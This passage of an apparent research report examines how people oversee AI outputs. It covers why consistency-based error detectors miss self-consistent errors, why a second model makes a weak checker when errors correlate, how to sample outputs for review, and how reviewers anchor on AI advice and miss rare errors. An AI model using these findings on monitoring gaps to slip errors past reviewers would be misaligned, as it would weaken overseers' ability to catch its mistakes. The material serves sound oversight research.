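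The method fails when a model repeats its errors. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the model gives the same wrong answer in 15 further attempts. They tested a standard detector that measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. The detector rated a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one 82% to 92% of the time when errors were inconsistent, but 36% to 54% of the time when they were self-consistent, compared with 50% for guessing.

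That failure follows almost from the definition, since the detector relies on disagreement between answers and self-consistent errors produce none. Among older open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), inconsistent errors, which a rerun can reveal, became much rarer as size increased, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or rose slightly.

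*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that even high agreement between a model's repeated answers can be poor evidence that they are right. The study ran three sizes of GPT-4.1, a 2025 model without reasoning training, 50 times per question on hard science and mathematics problems. The majority answer was more likely to be right when more of the 50 answers agreed, but the correlation was weak to moderate, between 0.20 and 0.59.

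The full-sized GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the three models on the science questions. On 77% of the questions, at least 80% of its answers agreed, but the majority answer was wrong on 48% of those. The majority answer was wrong on 52% of all the questions, so high agreement barely lowered the risk of error. A smaller version was about as accurate overall, but when its answers agreed that strongly, the majority answer was wrong only 36% of the time. Ding saw similar overconfidence in an exploratory check on Claude models.

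Disagreement between runs can also be a false alarm. Graham and colleagues point out that a model's answers may vary because the question is ambiguous or because the model has no reason to prefer one option. They wrote 175 questions designed to rule out both causes and asked each of 16 OpenAI and Anthropic models every question 20 times. Depending on the model, all 20 answers were compatible on 71% to 94% of the questions. A supervisor who reruns vaguer requests should expect more disagreement, though that disagreement may show that the request needs rewriting.

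Catching one random error may not help anyone find others. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that a model tends to get wrong in the same run. Ali found no sign of such groups when the model drew its answers independently. They appeared only when all the questions in a run shared worked examples or a random seed, which fixes the model's chance choices.

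### Whether stronger models make the same errors

A supervisor can also look for persistent errors by asking a second model. This works only if the two models tend to fail on different questions. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how much depends on this. If two models wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the chance that both accept it is

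*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

In one set of tests, Gorbett and colleagues read each model's verdicts from its internal activity and found that errors had a correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. If two models each accept 10% of false claims, they would both accept 4.2% of them at the higher correlation and 3.3% at the lower one, compared with 1% if their errors were unrelated. The measured reduction in shared errors was also small, from 9.8% of false claims for models from the same family to 8.9% for models from different families, and a second method of reading the verdicts showed no reduction.

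Gorbett and colleagues cite earlier research in which more capable models had more strongly correlated errors. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (October 2026) found something similar among copies of the same model. They had three copies of a model infer the habits or intentions of a teammate. The error rate fell from 32% for GPT-5.4-mini, the least accurate model, to 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, but the chance that all three copies were wrong about the same teammate fell only from 16% to 9%. So if one copy was wrong, the chance that the other two were also wrong rose from 50% to about 82%.

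Models from different companies often share errors too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3.

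Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. Among the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B kept repeating an error, Llama 3.1-70B kept repeating the same error on only 9.6%. But the Llama model was five times as large and may have known more of the answers, so this result does not show that equally strong models would differ this much in their weaknesses.

Studdiford and Lupyan's results and *Humanity's First Exam* show less evidence that models' errors are becoming more like people's. If stronger models increasingly fail where other models do and people do not, a second model is a poor check on the first, and people cannot rely on intuition to predict the errors. But a list of one model's known failures may help predict the next model's.

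### What people can anticipate

None of these experiments asked people to predict where a model would fail. The closest evidence is Vafa and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4 with Alpaca, and Stringham and colleagues' finding that there was less to teach users about GPT-4o's errors than about GPT-3.5's. Both results fit the claim that better models' errors are harder to anticipate, but neither study compared people's actual predictions for a weak model and a strong one.

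A direct test would have the same people predict, question by question, whether each model will succeed. Researchers would then need to measure how well the predictions separate each model's right answers from its wrong ones. Just counting correct predictions would make the more accurate model look more predictable, because someone who always predicts success will be right 90% of the time about a model with a 10% error rate and 99% about one with a 1% error rate.

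Even if a better model's errors are just as patterned, people may take longer to learn the pattern because they see fewer examples. A supervisor who wants to study 20 errors has to check about 200 outputs from a model that is wrong 10% of the time, but about 2,000 from one that is wrong 1% of the time. By then the developer may have released a new model, and the supervisor's notes will help only with errors that both models make.

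## Choosing which outputs to check: at random or where the task looks hard

A supervisor who cannot read every output may start with the tasks that look hard. Whether this works better than choosing at random depends on what the checks are for and on whether the system makes more errors on those tasks.

### Catching errors and estimating the error rate

Catching errors and estimating how often the system is wrong often call for different samples.

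Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 30 are wrong, and a reviewer has time to check 100. Of the 1,000 outputs, 200 come from tasks that look hard. Assume the reviewer notices every error in the outputs they check, although real reviewers miss some.

Under uniform sampling, the reviewer picks 100 outputs at random from all 1,000 and catches 3 errors on average. Under difficulty-targeted sampling, the reviewer picks 100 at random from the 200 that look hard and catches, on average, half of the errors in those 200.

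| Errors among the 200 hard-looking outputs | Errors caught by targeting (average) | Error rate in the checked outputs | Error rate in the 900 unchecked outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 12 | 12% | 2.0% |
| 6 | 3 | 3% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 1 | 1% | 3.2% |

If 24 of the 30 errors are in the hard-looking group, targeting that group catches four times as many errors as random sampling. If 6 are, the group has a fifth of the outputs and a fifth of the errors, so apparent difficulty doesn't predict errors and targeting has no advantage. If only 2 are, the system does better on tasks that look hard, and targeting catches a third as many errors as random sampling.

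*Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the last column. If *e* is the overall error rate, *R* the share of errors caught and *b* the share of outputs checked, the error rate in the unchecked outputs is

*e*(1 − *R*) / (1 − *b*)

In the top row, the error rate among the unread outputs is 0.03 × 0.6 / 0.9, or 2%. Catching 40% of the errors therefore lowers that rate by only a third, from 3% to 2%. Once *e* and *b* are known, *R* and the remaining error rate can each be calculated from the other, so a report that gives both adds no evidence beyond what either one provides.

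Any of the three rows could describe a real system. Within one kind of task, how hard people find a question is a fair guide to where models make errors. But across the varied tasks that Kelly and colleagues tested, models tended to do worse where people did better.

Even so, a reviewer who only wants to catch errors can try targeting without being very confident that difficulty predicts them. In this example, targeting can catch 9 more errors than random checking, and at worst it catches 3 fewer. If the two lower rows are equally likely, targeting catches more errors on average as long as the top row has more than a 10% chance of being true.

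### When hard outputs take longer to check

That calculation assumes that every check takes the same time. Suppose instead that a hard-looking output takes 15 minutes to check and any other output takes 5. A uniform sample of 100 contains about 20 hard-looking outputs, so it takes 700 minutes. A reviewer who checks only hard-looking outputs can check about 47 in that time.

Targeting now catches 5.6 errors on average if 24 are in the hard-looking group, 1.4 if 6 are, and 0.5 if 2 are. Uniform sampling still catches 3. Targeting therefore catches fewer errors than uniform sampling even when difficulty is uninformative, and it is worthwhile only if the top row has about a 44% chance of being true, rather than 10%. A reviewer who wants to catch as many errors as possible should compare groups by their error rate divided by the time per check.

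### Why a targeted sample gives the wrong error rate

The true error rate is 3% in every row of the table, but a supervisor who assumed the targeted sample was representative would estimate it at 12%, 3% or 1%. An estimate of 12% might lead the supervisor to abandon a useful system. An estimate of 1% is more dangerous, because it would encourage the supervisor to check less when most of the errors are in outputs nobody has read.

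*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) shows how much a sample of hard cases can distort a measurement. Crayton compared another AI model's labels with those of an automatic scorer, which flags responses where a language model makes unsupported claims, for instance about a film that does not exist. Among responses to a neutral follow-up question, 67% of the scorer's flags matched the other model's labels in a sample rich in difficult cases, compared with 96% in a representative sample. The 96% figure comes from only 24 flags, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

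A reviewer can correct for uneven sampling if every output had some chance of selection. Let *N* be the number of outputs and *S* the set that the reviewer checks. For each output *i*, let *y*ᵢ be 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let πᵢ be its inclusion probability, the chance that the sampling plan would select it. The Horvitz-Thompson estimate of the error rate, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952, is

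(1/*N*) × sum over *i* in *S* of *y*ᵢ/πᵢ

Suppose the reviewer checks 80 of the 200 hard-looking outputs and 20 of the other 800. The inclusion probabilities are 0.4 and 0.025, so each error found in a hard-looking output counts as 2.5 errors and each error found elsewhere counts as 40. If 24 of the 30 errors are in the hard-looking group, the reviewer will find an average of 9.6 of them and 0.15 of the other 6. The weighted total is then 24 + 6 = 30 on average, which gives the correct rate of 3%. Without the weights, the estimate would be nearly 10%.

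The estimate is right on average, but a single sample can give one far from the true rate. About 86% of the time, the reviewer will find no errors among the 20 other outputs and will estimate a rate of around 2.4%. Finding one error there would raise the estimate by 4 percentage points. If the reviewer had checked only hard-looking outputs, the others would have had no chance of being selected, and no weighting could have fixed the estimate.

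### How to divide the checks between groups

Stratified sampling means dividing the outputs into groups, or strata, and drawing a random sample from each. Let *N*ₕ be the number of outputs in group *h*, *n*ₕ the number checked, and *x*ₕ the share of those that are wrong. The estimated error rate is

sum over *h* of (*N*ₕ/*N*) × *x*ₕ

which gives the same answer as Horvitz-Thompson weighting. Its expected squared error is

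sum over *h* of (*N*ₕ/*N*)² × *S*ₕ² × (1/*n*ₕ − 1/*N*ₕ)

where *S*ₕ is the standard deviation of the outcomes in the group. If a share *p*ₕ of the group's outputs are wrong, *S*ₕ is approximately √(*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)). It is zero when a group is all right or all wrong, because one check would then reveal everything about the group.

The simplest plan, proportional allocation, gives each group a share of the checks equal to its share of the outputs. Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, minimises the expected squared error for a total of *n* checks by setting

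*n*ₕ = *n* × *N*ₕ*S*ₕ / (sum over all groups *j* of *N*ⱼ*S*ⱼ)

If 24 errors are in the hard-looking group, *S*ₕ is about 0.33 there and 0.09 elsewhere. Neyman allocation then assigns about 49 checks to the hard-looking outputs and 51 to the rest. A reviewer who wanted only to catch errors would use all 100 checks on the hard-looking outputs.

The table compares five plans. Each cell gives the average number of errors caught, followed by the standard error of the estimated rate, which is roughly how far a typical estimate falls from the true 3%.

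| Plan for 100 checks | 24 errors look hard | 6 errors look hard | 2 errors look hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at random from all outputs | 3.0; 1.6 points | 3.0; 1.6 points | 3.0; 1.6 points |
| 20 hard-looking, 80 others | 3.0; 1.6 points | 3.0; 1.6 points | 3.0; 1.6 points |
| 49 hard-looking, 51 others | 6.3; 1.2 points | 3.0; 1.9 points | 2.3; 2.0 points |
| 80 hard-looking, 20 others | 9.8; 1.6 points | 3.0; 3.0 points | 1.5; 3.3 points |
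| 100 hard-looking | 12.0; no estimate | 3.0; no estimate | 1.0; no estimate |

Splitting the checks 49 to 51 is a good compromise if difficulty is as informative as the reviewer thinks. In that case, the split has 37% less squared error than proportional allocation and catches twice as many errors. If the relation between difficulty and errors is reversed, the split has 54% more squared error than proportional allocation and catches fewer errors.

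The same principle applies to single outputs. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) describes the ideal plan as selecting each output with a probability proportional to the square root of what it adds to the variance. Under this rule, an output with a 50% chance of being wrong should be about five times as likely to be checked as one with a 1% chance, even though checking it is fifty times as likely to catch an error.

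### What a clean sample proves

If a reviewer checks *n* randomly chosen outputs and finds no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of *n* correct outputs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*. The limit is therefore about 3% after 100 random checks without an error, and about 0.3% after 1,000.

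The rule applies only to the outputs from which the reviewer drew the sample. If 100 checks of hard-looking outputs find no errors, that is good evidence about the hard-looking group, but the result would be the same even if a quarter of the other outputs were wrong. A larger sample also doesn't reveal errors that the reviewer consistently misses. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) found a similar limit when a single AI model scores other models' answers on a numerical scale. Beyond a certain point, scoring more answers barely makes the comparison more reliable.

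Targeted checks can still show that a system has a weak spot. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) presents tests for auditors who choose each case based on earlier results and stop when they like. Ordinary significance tests fail under those conditions because an auditor who keeps looking will eventually find a pattern that arose by chance.

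Suppose a supervisor requires a success rate of at least 90% on every sizeable group of tasks, but suspects that the rate is only 60% on some. The supervisor starts with an evidence score of 1, then repeatedly picks a suspicious group and checks a random output from it. Each error multiplies the score by 0.4/0.1 = 4, and each success multiplies it by 0.6/0.9, or two-thirds. If every group meets the 90% standard, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Three errors in five checks bring it to about 28, which is enough to conclude that some group falls short.

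In their experiments, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues sometimes needed only about 20 observations to reach a conclusion. But this kind of audit cannot estimate the average error rate, and a system that passes may still have weak spots if the auditor's search was not good enough to find them.

### How much better sampling has saved in practice

Like supervisors, researchers who evaluate language models find expert checks expensive, but they can easily use a computer to guess where a model will fail. Active testing uses such guesses to choose which answers to check, then weights the results. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025), a surrogate model, sometimes much smaller than the one under test, estimated which answers were likely to be wrong. On simple text-classification tasks, this typically reduced the error in the performance estimate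 by 25% to 50% compared with uniform sampling.

It did badly in one case, when the larger surrogate was used to help test a 70-billion-parameter model on film reviews. Berrada and colleagues traced this to errors in the answer key. Of the 45 reviews on which the model had seemed most badly wrong, 75% were mislabeled. A reviewer who checks the outputs that look most suspicious may likewise end up with an unusual number of cases where the reviewer is wrong and the AI is right.

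*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapted this method to models that write longer answers and found it no better than uniform sampling. An answer that the surrogate wrongly rated as safe was unlikely to be sampled, but when it was, its huge weight distorted the estimate. The error that counts as 40 in the example above has the same effect.

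They then tried a stratified design, grouping the questions by how much a surrogate's ten answers to each one differed in meaning. They used the surrogate's consistency to approximate Neyman allocation, but added a constant to stop any group's share of the checks from falling too low. This matched the precision of uniform sampling with 15% to 28% fewer checks, for example 22 instead of 30 on a set of graduate-level science questions.

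Much of the benefit can come from dividing outputs into groups and sampling each group in proportion to its size. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with others on existing human judgements of AI outputs, using ten groups based on an AI judge's score. When the task was to estimate which of two responses people preferred, sampling without these groups gave squared errors 7% to 62% higher.

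Giving more checks to groups where the judge's scores implied more variation did not reliably reduce error. Liu, Zou and colleagues tried this on 19 systems that answer questions and cite evidence, with 250 checks for each system's 1,000 answers. Compared with proportional allocation, squared error fell for 13 systems and rose for six, with changes ranging from a 49.5% decrease to a 71.7% increase.

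The worst result came when the judge was overconfident. It gave one group of answers scores close to 1, meaning the cited evidence almost certainly supported them, so the formula cut that group's checks from 25 to five. But people had found support for only 77% of those answers. Making the judges' probabilities more extreme raised squared error in 26 of 27 tests.

AI scores can also improve an estimate after the checks are done, a method called model-assisted estimation. Suppose a reviewer finds errors in 4% of a sample, and an AI judge predicted errors in 7% of the sampled outputs but only 5% of all outputs. The sample probably contains more than its share of bad outputs, so the reviewer subtracts the 2-point difference and estimates an error rate of 2% across all outputs.

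Liu, Zou and colleagues found that this kind of correction helped considerably when they had not grouped outputs by score. When they used ten groups, even the best linear correction reduced squared error by only another 1% to 5%, because grouping had already captured most of the information in the scores. They recommend starting with proportional sampling within score groups and adding complications only when there is evidence that they help.

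These methods reduce the number of checks needed to estimate an error rate by perhaps a quarter. Targeting can help much more with catching errors (it catches four times as many in the worked example), but only if the reviewer knows where the errors are.

### Keeping a random share

A reviewer can target most checks at outputs where the task looks hard and choose the rest at random from the other outputs. The random checks make it possible to estimate the overall error rate. They also let the reviewer test the targeting by comparing how often outputs are wrong in each group.

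This test can be slow. In the plan with 80 hard-looking outputs and 20 others, the reviewer may find errors in about 12% of the hard-looking outputs and none in the others. But from 20 clean checks, the reviewer can conclude only that the error rate elsewhere is below roughly 15%, which doesn't establish that the hard-looking outputs are riskier. To show that the rate elsewhere is below 3%, the reviewer would need 100 clean checks, which would take five such batches. If a few of those checks found errors, it would take longer.

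*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) used a pilot audit to decide where to check next. In a pilot of 350 LinkedIn records, the AI model Qwen had wrongly passed over 62 and wrongly flagged 8, so the next checks went to records it had not flagged. Reviewing only the flagged records would have missed most of the errors. After a rule about location was added, Qwen wrongly passed over 28 of the pilot records and wrongly flagged 12, and the recommendation changed to checking both groups.

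Small pilots can also give misleading results. In a simulation in the same paper, false flags caused 88% of the distortion in the final results. The estimate from a pilot of 400 records was only 55%, which led to a recommendation to check both groups. With a pilot of 1,500 records, the estimate was 79% and the recommendation was correctly to check the flagged records. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a proof that when the standard deviations come from a small pilot, Neyman allocation can be less efficient than giving every group the same number of checks.

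Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, designed a mixed plan that adjusts itself. Each output arrives with a score for how trustworthy it seems. The auditor checks every output that scores below a threshold, and checks each of the others with a small probability γ. Whenever a check finds an error, the threshold changes by

η(1 − π − α)/π

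Here α is the share of errors the user will allow to escape, η sets the step size, and π is the probability of checking the output, which is 1 below the threshold and γ above it.

With α at 10%, γ at 5% and η at 0.01, finding an error that scored below the threshold lowers the threshold by 0.001, and finding one that scored above it raises the threshold by 0.17. The second step is much larger because an error found by a 5% spot-check represents about 20 similar errors, 19 of which would have escaped. If the scores are useless, the threshold keeps rising until the auditor is checking nearly everything. Poor scores therefore take more of the user's time but do not let more errors through in the long run.

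Gibbs and colleagues prove that the share of errors that escape differs from the target α by at most (1/η + 1/γ) divided by the expected number of errors. With the settings above, this bound is 120 divided by the expected number of errors. For a batch with 30 expected errors, the bound is 4, which guarantees nothing because a share can't be off by more than 1. To guarantee a result within 5 percentage points of the target, a user would need 2,400 expected errors, or 80,000 outputs at a 3% error rate.

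For systems that rarely err, Gibbs and colleagues offer a version that limits unchecked errors as a share of all outputs. After 80,000 outputs, that share would exceed its target by at most 0.15 percentage points. Both versions assume that auditors are always right and that every check costs the same.

### Targeting by stakes

A reviewer who doesn't know which outputs are wrong may still know where an error would do the most harm. Suppose each of the 1,000 outputs has a 3% chance of being wrong. An error costs $500 in the 50 outputs that concern large payments and $10 in any of the others.

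Checking a uniform random sample of 100 outputs prevents about $104 of harm on average. A reviewer who checks all 50 large payments and 50 other outputs catches the same number of errors, 3 on average, but prevents $765 of harm out of an expected total of $1,035. This method doesn't depend on predicting errors, so it works even if difficulty is useless as a guide. But the reviewer must be able to see the stakes in advance. An error can turn a routine reply into an expensive promise, so the reviewer still needs to sample the outputs that look low-stakes.

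Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, combine stakes with the chance of error and the ease of correction. They rank each output by

*r* × *c* × *h* / *q*

where *r* is the estimated risk that it is wrong, *c* is how easily a reviewer could correct it, *h* is how much harm the error would do, and *q* is the cost of the review. They tested this on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims. Half of the answers contained errors that they had planted, and the review budget covered 144 answers.

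Ranking by risk alone and ranking by the full formula selected almost the same number of wrong answers, close to the maximum of 144. But about 102 of the wrong answers the formula selected could be corrected from the available evidence, compared with 43 for risk alone.

However, the formula left more serious errors unreviewed than ranking by risk did, because the errors with the highest assumed severity were also among the hardest to correct. Park and colleagues give no credit for spotting an error that the reviewer cannot correct, but in practice the reviewer could withhold the answer. When withholding is acceptable, the harm an error could cause should matter much more, and ease of correction much less. Park and colleagues also assigned the severity values themselves and used no human reviewers.

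Checking the outputs most likely to be wrong also remains useful if the signal used to pick them has passed a test on fresh outputs. That test has to cover the cases that matter as well as the average. *DelistBench* (2026) used estimated risk to decide which AI-written records of corporate events to accept without review, aiming to keep errors below 5%. On new records, Gemini 3.6 Flash met the target with an error rate of 3.7%, but GPT-5.6 Luna missed it with 6.8%.

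Even the good averages came mainly from records with no event to report, which are easy to get right. Among the accepted records that did involve an event, between 44% and 71% were wrong, depending on the model. The method accepted too few of these records to affect the average much, but the database would have been a poor source for anyone looking for events.

### Reviewing food-benefit payments

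The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households in the United States buy food, already uses separate samples to measure payment errors and to prevent them. State auditors measure errors by investigating a random sample of cases every month. Some states also have experienced staff check selected cases before any money goes out. From October 2027, states where errors amount to 6% or more of benefits will have to pay part of the programme's cost, so states have a strong reason to choose well which cases to check before payment.

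Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated three ways of choosing what to review. In the first, a statistical model ranks cases by their risk of error, and reviewers search each case for problems. In the second, an AI system reads the files and flags specific discrepancies, such as a wage that does not match a payslip. In the third, reviewers check the AI's flags in order of risk, then search the riskiest unflagged cases. Most of the errors come from caseworkers and applicants rather than AI, but reviewers face the same choice about where to look as people checking AI outputs.

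| Method | States brought below 6%, out of 27 |
|---|---|
| Risk ranking | 25 |
| AI flags | 19 |
| Both combined | 26 |

The 27 include the District of Columbia. AI flags alone did worst because the simulated system could not detect problems that did not show up in the file, such as income from a job the applicant never mentioned. Where both risk ranking and the combined method reached the target, risk ranking typically took about seven times as much of reviewers' time.

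Chohlas-Wood also tested the risk ranking with perfect information about which cases contained errors. It still typically cost three times as much as the combined method. Knowing that a case contains an error is less useful if the reviewer has to search the whole file to find it.

The size of that advantage depends heavily on the assumptions, since nobody has measured how well AI can find these errors. The simulation assumes that checking a flag takes 5 minutes, that 80% of flags are real, and that reviewers correct 80% of the real ones, so each correction takes about 8 minutes on average. It also assumes that searching one part of a case takes 10 minutes and succeeds half the time, so a correction takes an average of 20 minutes even when every search is in the right place. When Chohlas-Wood raised the search success rate to 80%, the cost ratio fell from seven to 2.8.

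The quality of the risk model also depended on random audits. It learned from two years of them, and Chohlas-Wood tested it on a third year. If the state had kept records only of the cases that looked suspicious, the model could not have learned how often the others were wrong.

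## Whether reviewers notice an error when they look at it

Reviewers often open a wrong output and don't see that it is wrong. The sampling plans above mostly don't account for these missed errors, which make every plan less useful.

### What a low detection rate does to a sampling plan

If reviewers notice a fraction *d* of the errors they look at (the detection rate), a review plan catches *d* times the number of wrong outputs it sends them. The table applies this to the earlier example of 1,000 outputs with 30 errors, 24 of which are among the 200 outputs that look hard.

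| Outputs checked | Wrong outputs examined (average) | Caught if *d* is 100% | Caught if *d* is 40% | Errors left if *d* is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 30 | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| 100 that look hard | 12 | 12 | 4.8 | 25.2 |
| 100 at random | 3 | 3 | 1.2 | 28.8 |

A reviewer who reads every output but notices only 40% of the errors lets 18 through. The same number would get through if a reviewer read only 100 hard-looking outputs and caught every error in them, which would take a tenth of the time.

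Missed errors also make the system look better than it is. The reviewer who reads everything finds 12 errors and reports an error rate of 1.2% when the true rate is 3%. If a share *p* of outputs are wrong, a random check reveals an error with probability *pd*, so after *n* checks that find nothing, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the error rate of about 3/(*nd*) instead of 3/*n*. After 100 such checks, the limit is 7.5% instead of 3%.

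Reviewers can also notice errors more often in some kinds of output than in others. In the 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues, people accepted many wrong answers to tasks that they knew were hard. Suppose 1,000 outputs contain 30 errors and 200 of the outputs look hard. Reviewers notice 20% of the errors in the hard-looking outputs and 60% of the errors in the rest. If the hard-looking outputs contain 24 of the errors, checking 100 of them catches 2.4 errors on average, compared with 0.8 for checking 100 outputs at random. If they contain only 6 of the errors, checking 100 of them catches 0.6, compared with 1.6 for random checks.

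A high detection rate isn't enough by itself, since a reviewer who rejects everything has a detection rate of 100%. The false alarm rate, which is the share of correct outputs that a reviewer rejects, also matters. If this rate is 10%, the reviewer who catches 12 errors in the example also rejects 97 of the 970 correct outputs.

### Seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers usually see the AI's answer before forming their own, and a plausible answer can anchor their judgement. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, looked for this effect in tasks that resemble oversight work. The team, led by Sampura Research, included researchers from Stanford and the UK AI Security Institute. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether a household robot should carry out an instruction or whether a chatbot's last message was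 deceptive.

Some people answered alone. Others saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in random order, each with a short reason. A third group worked with Gemini 3 Flash, which split each question into steps, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person. Three people answered each question under each condition, and only their most common answer counted.

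| Questions | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with AI help |
|---|---|---|
| **Help from Sonnet** | | |
| Sonnet right | 76% | 84% |
| Sonnet wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| All | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| **Help from Gemini** | | |
| Gemini right | 78% | 89% |
| Gemini wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| All | 62.5% | 64.5% |

Sonnet got about 1,370 of the questions wrong. People working alone answered about 500 of these correctly, while people with Sonnet's help answered about 280 correctly. Overall accuracy barely changed, because people with help agreed with Sonnet more often when it was right. A manager who tracked only overall accuracy would not have noticed that reviewers corrected far fewer of Sonnet's errors.

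AI help also made people worse at spotting danger. On detailed robot plans that were unsafe, their accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's. Giving people a list of possible answers did little to prevent this. On questions about deception where Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time, even though they could not see which answer was Sonnet's top one.

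These comparisons are weaker evidence than a randomised trial because there is no record that the researchers assigned people to conditions at random. The researchers also judged Sonnet right or wrong by answers it gave separately, which sometimes differed from the advice people saw. The effect varied by task. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on questions about bias, but Sonnet's candidates lowered it by 26 points on factual questions, where Sonnet had no search engine.

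*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. The researchers told participants that the system was 96% accurate, but had edited its advice to be right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half of the participants saw the advice before judging each recording, while the other half judged it first, then saw the advice and could change their answer.

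Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Because there were only two possible answers and the advice was always wrong, the 58% in the last block is also the detection rate, and participants followed the other 42% of the wrong recommendations. The recordings had not become harder, since participants who judged them before seeing the advice were about as accurate in those initial judgments as they had been at the start.

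Only 12.5% of participants mentioned unprompted that the system was failing, and 37.5% did when the researchers asked directly about changes. Participants had an extra clue in the last block, where the picture of the sound wave did not match the sound. The trial cannot separate the effect of this mismatch from that of the wrong advice.

Deferring to the system was reasonable, given what participants had heard about it. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time alone, the system is right 96% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. When the two disagree, either the system is right and the doctor wrong (0.96 × 0.2 = 0.192) or the reverse (0.04 × 0.8 = 0.032). The system is therefore right in about 86% of disagreements. A doctor who believes the advertised accuracy should usually defer, and will keep deferring after the system breaks down unless something changes that belief. In the trial,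 participants' confidence in their own first judgements fell sooner than their trust in the system. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* likewise concludes that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts AI suggestions.

### Errors that leave nothing to see

A reviewer can also miss an error because the information that would expose it is not on the screen. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an AI agent that carries out tasks in a web browser, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer.

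The agent's most common error, which occurred six times, was estimating the child's ticket price after failing to find it. Three participants noticed, but none worked out the right answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. The agent's record of its steps was long and repetitive, and many people looked mainly at the final answer, a habit that *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) also describes.

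In the later studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. They checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. Mitchell and colleagues list similar shortcuts from other research, including treating fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy and assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests.

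In one question from Shi and colleagues' study, people had to choose which of two replies a user had preferred. One reply ended by asking about a film the user had watched. All three people working alone correctly chose that reply. Sonnet's stated reason for rejecting it was that the question about the film seemed out of place, and all three people who saw this reason chose the other reply. None of them could see the earlier conversation to check whether the film had already come up.

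### When errors become rare

People searching for something miss it more often when it rarely appears. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people in an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

Experts, too, are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 scans in a session where cancer was common. Radiologists missed a much larger share of the cancers during normal work than in that session.

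Researchers explain the effect by separating two things that determine how many targets a person reports. If *H* is the share of targets the person reports and *F* is the false alarm rate, then

sensitivity = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion = −(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)) / 2

where *z* converts a probability into standard deviations on a normal curve. Sensitivity measures how well the person can tell targets from everything else, and the criterion measures how much evidence they want before reporting one. Someone who reports 93% of targets with 15% false alarms has a sensitivity of about 2.5. If that person becomes more cautious and reports only 70% of targets, with the same sensitivity, false alarms fall to about 2%.

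*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one rose sharply, while their sensitivity did not change significantly. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices. The size of the shift is uncertain, partly because smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can be a sign that weak results went unpublished.

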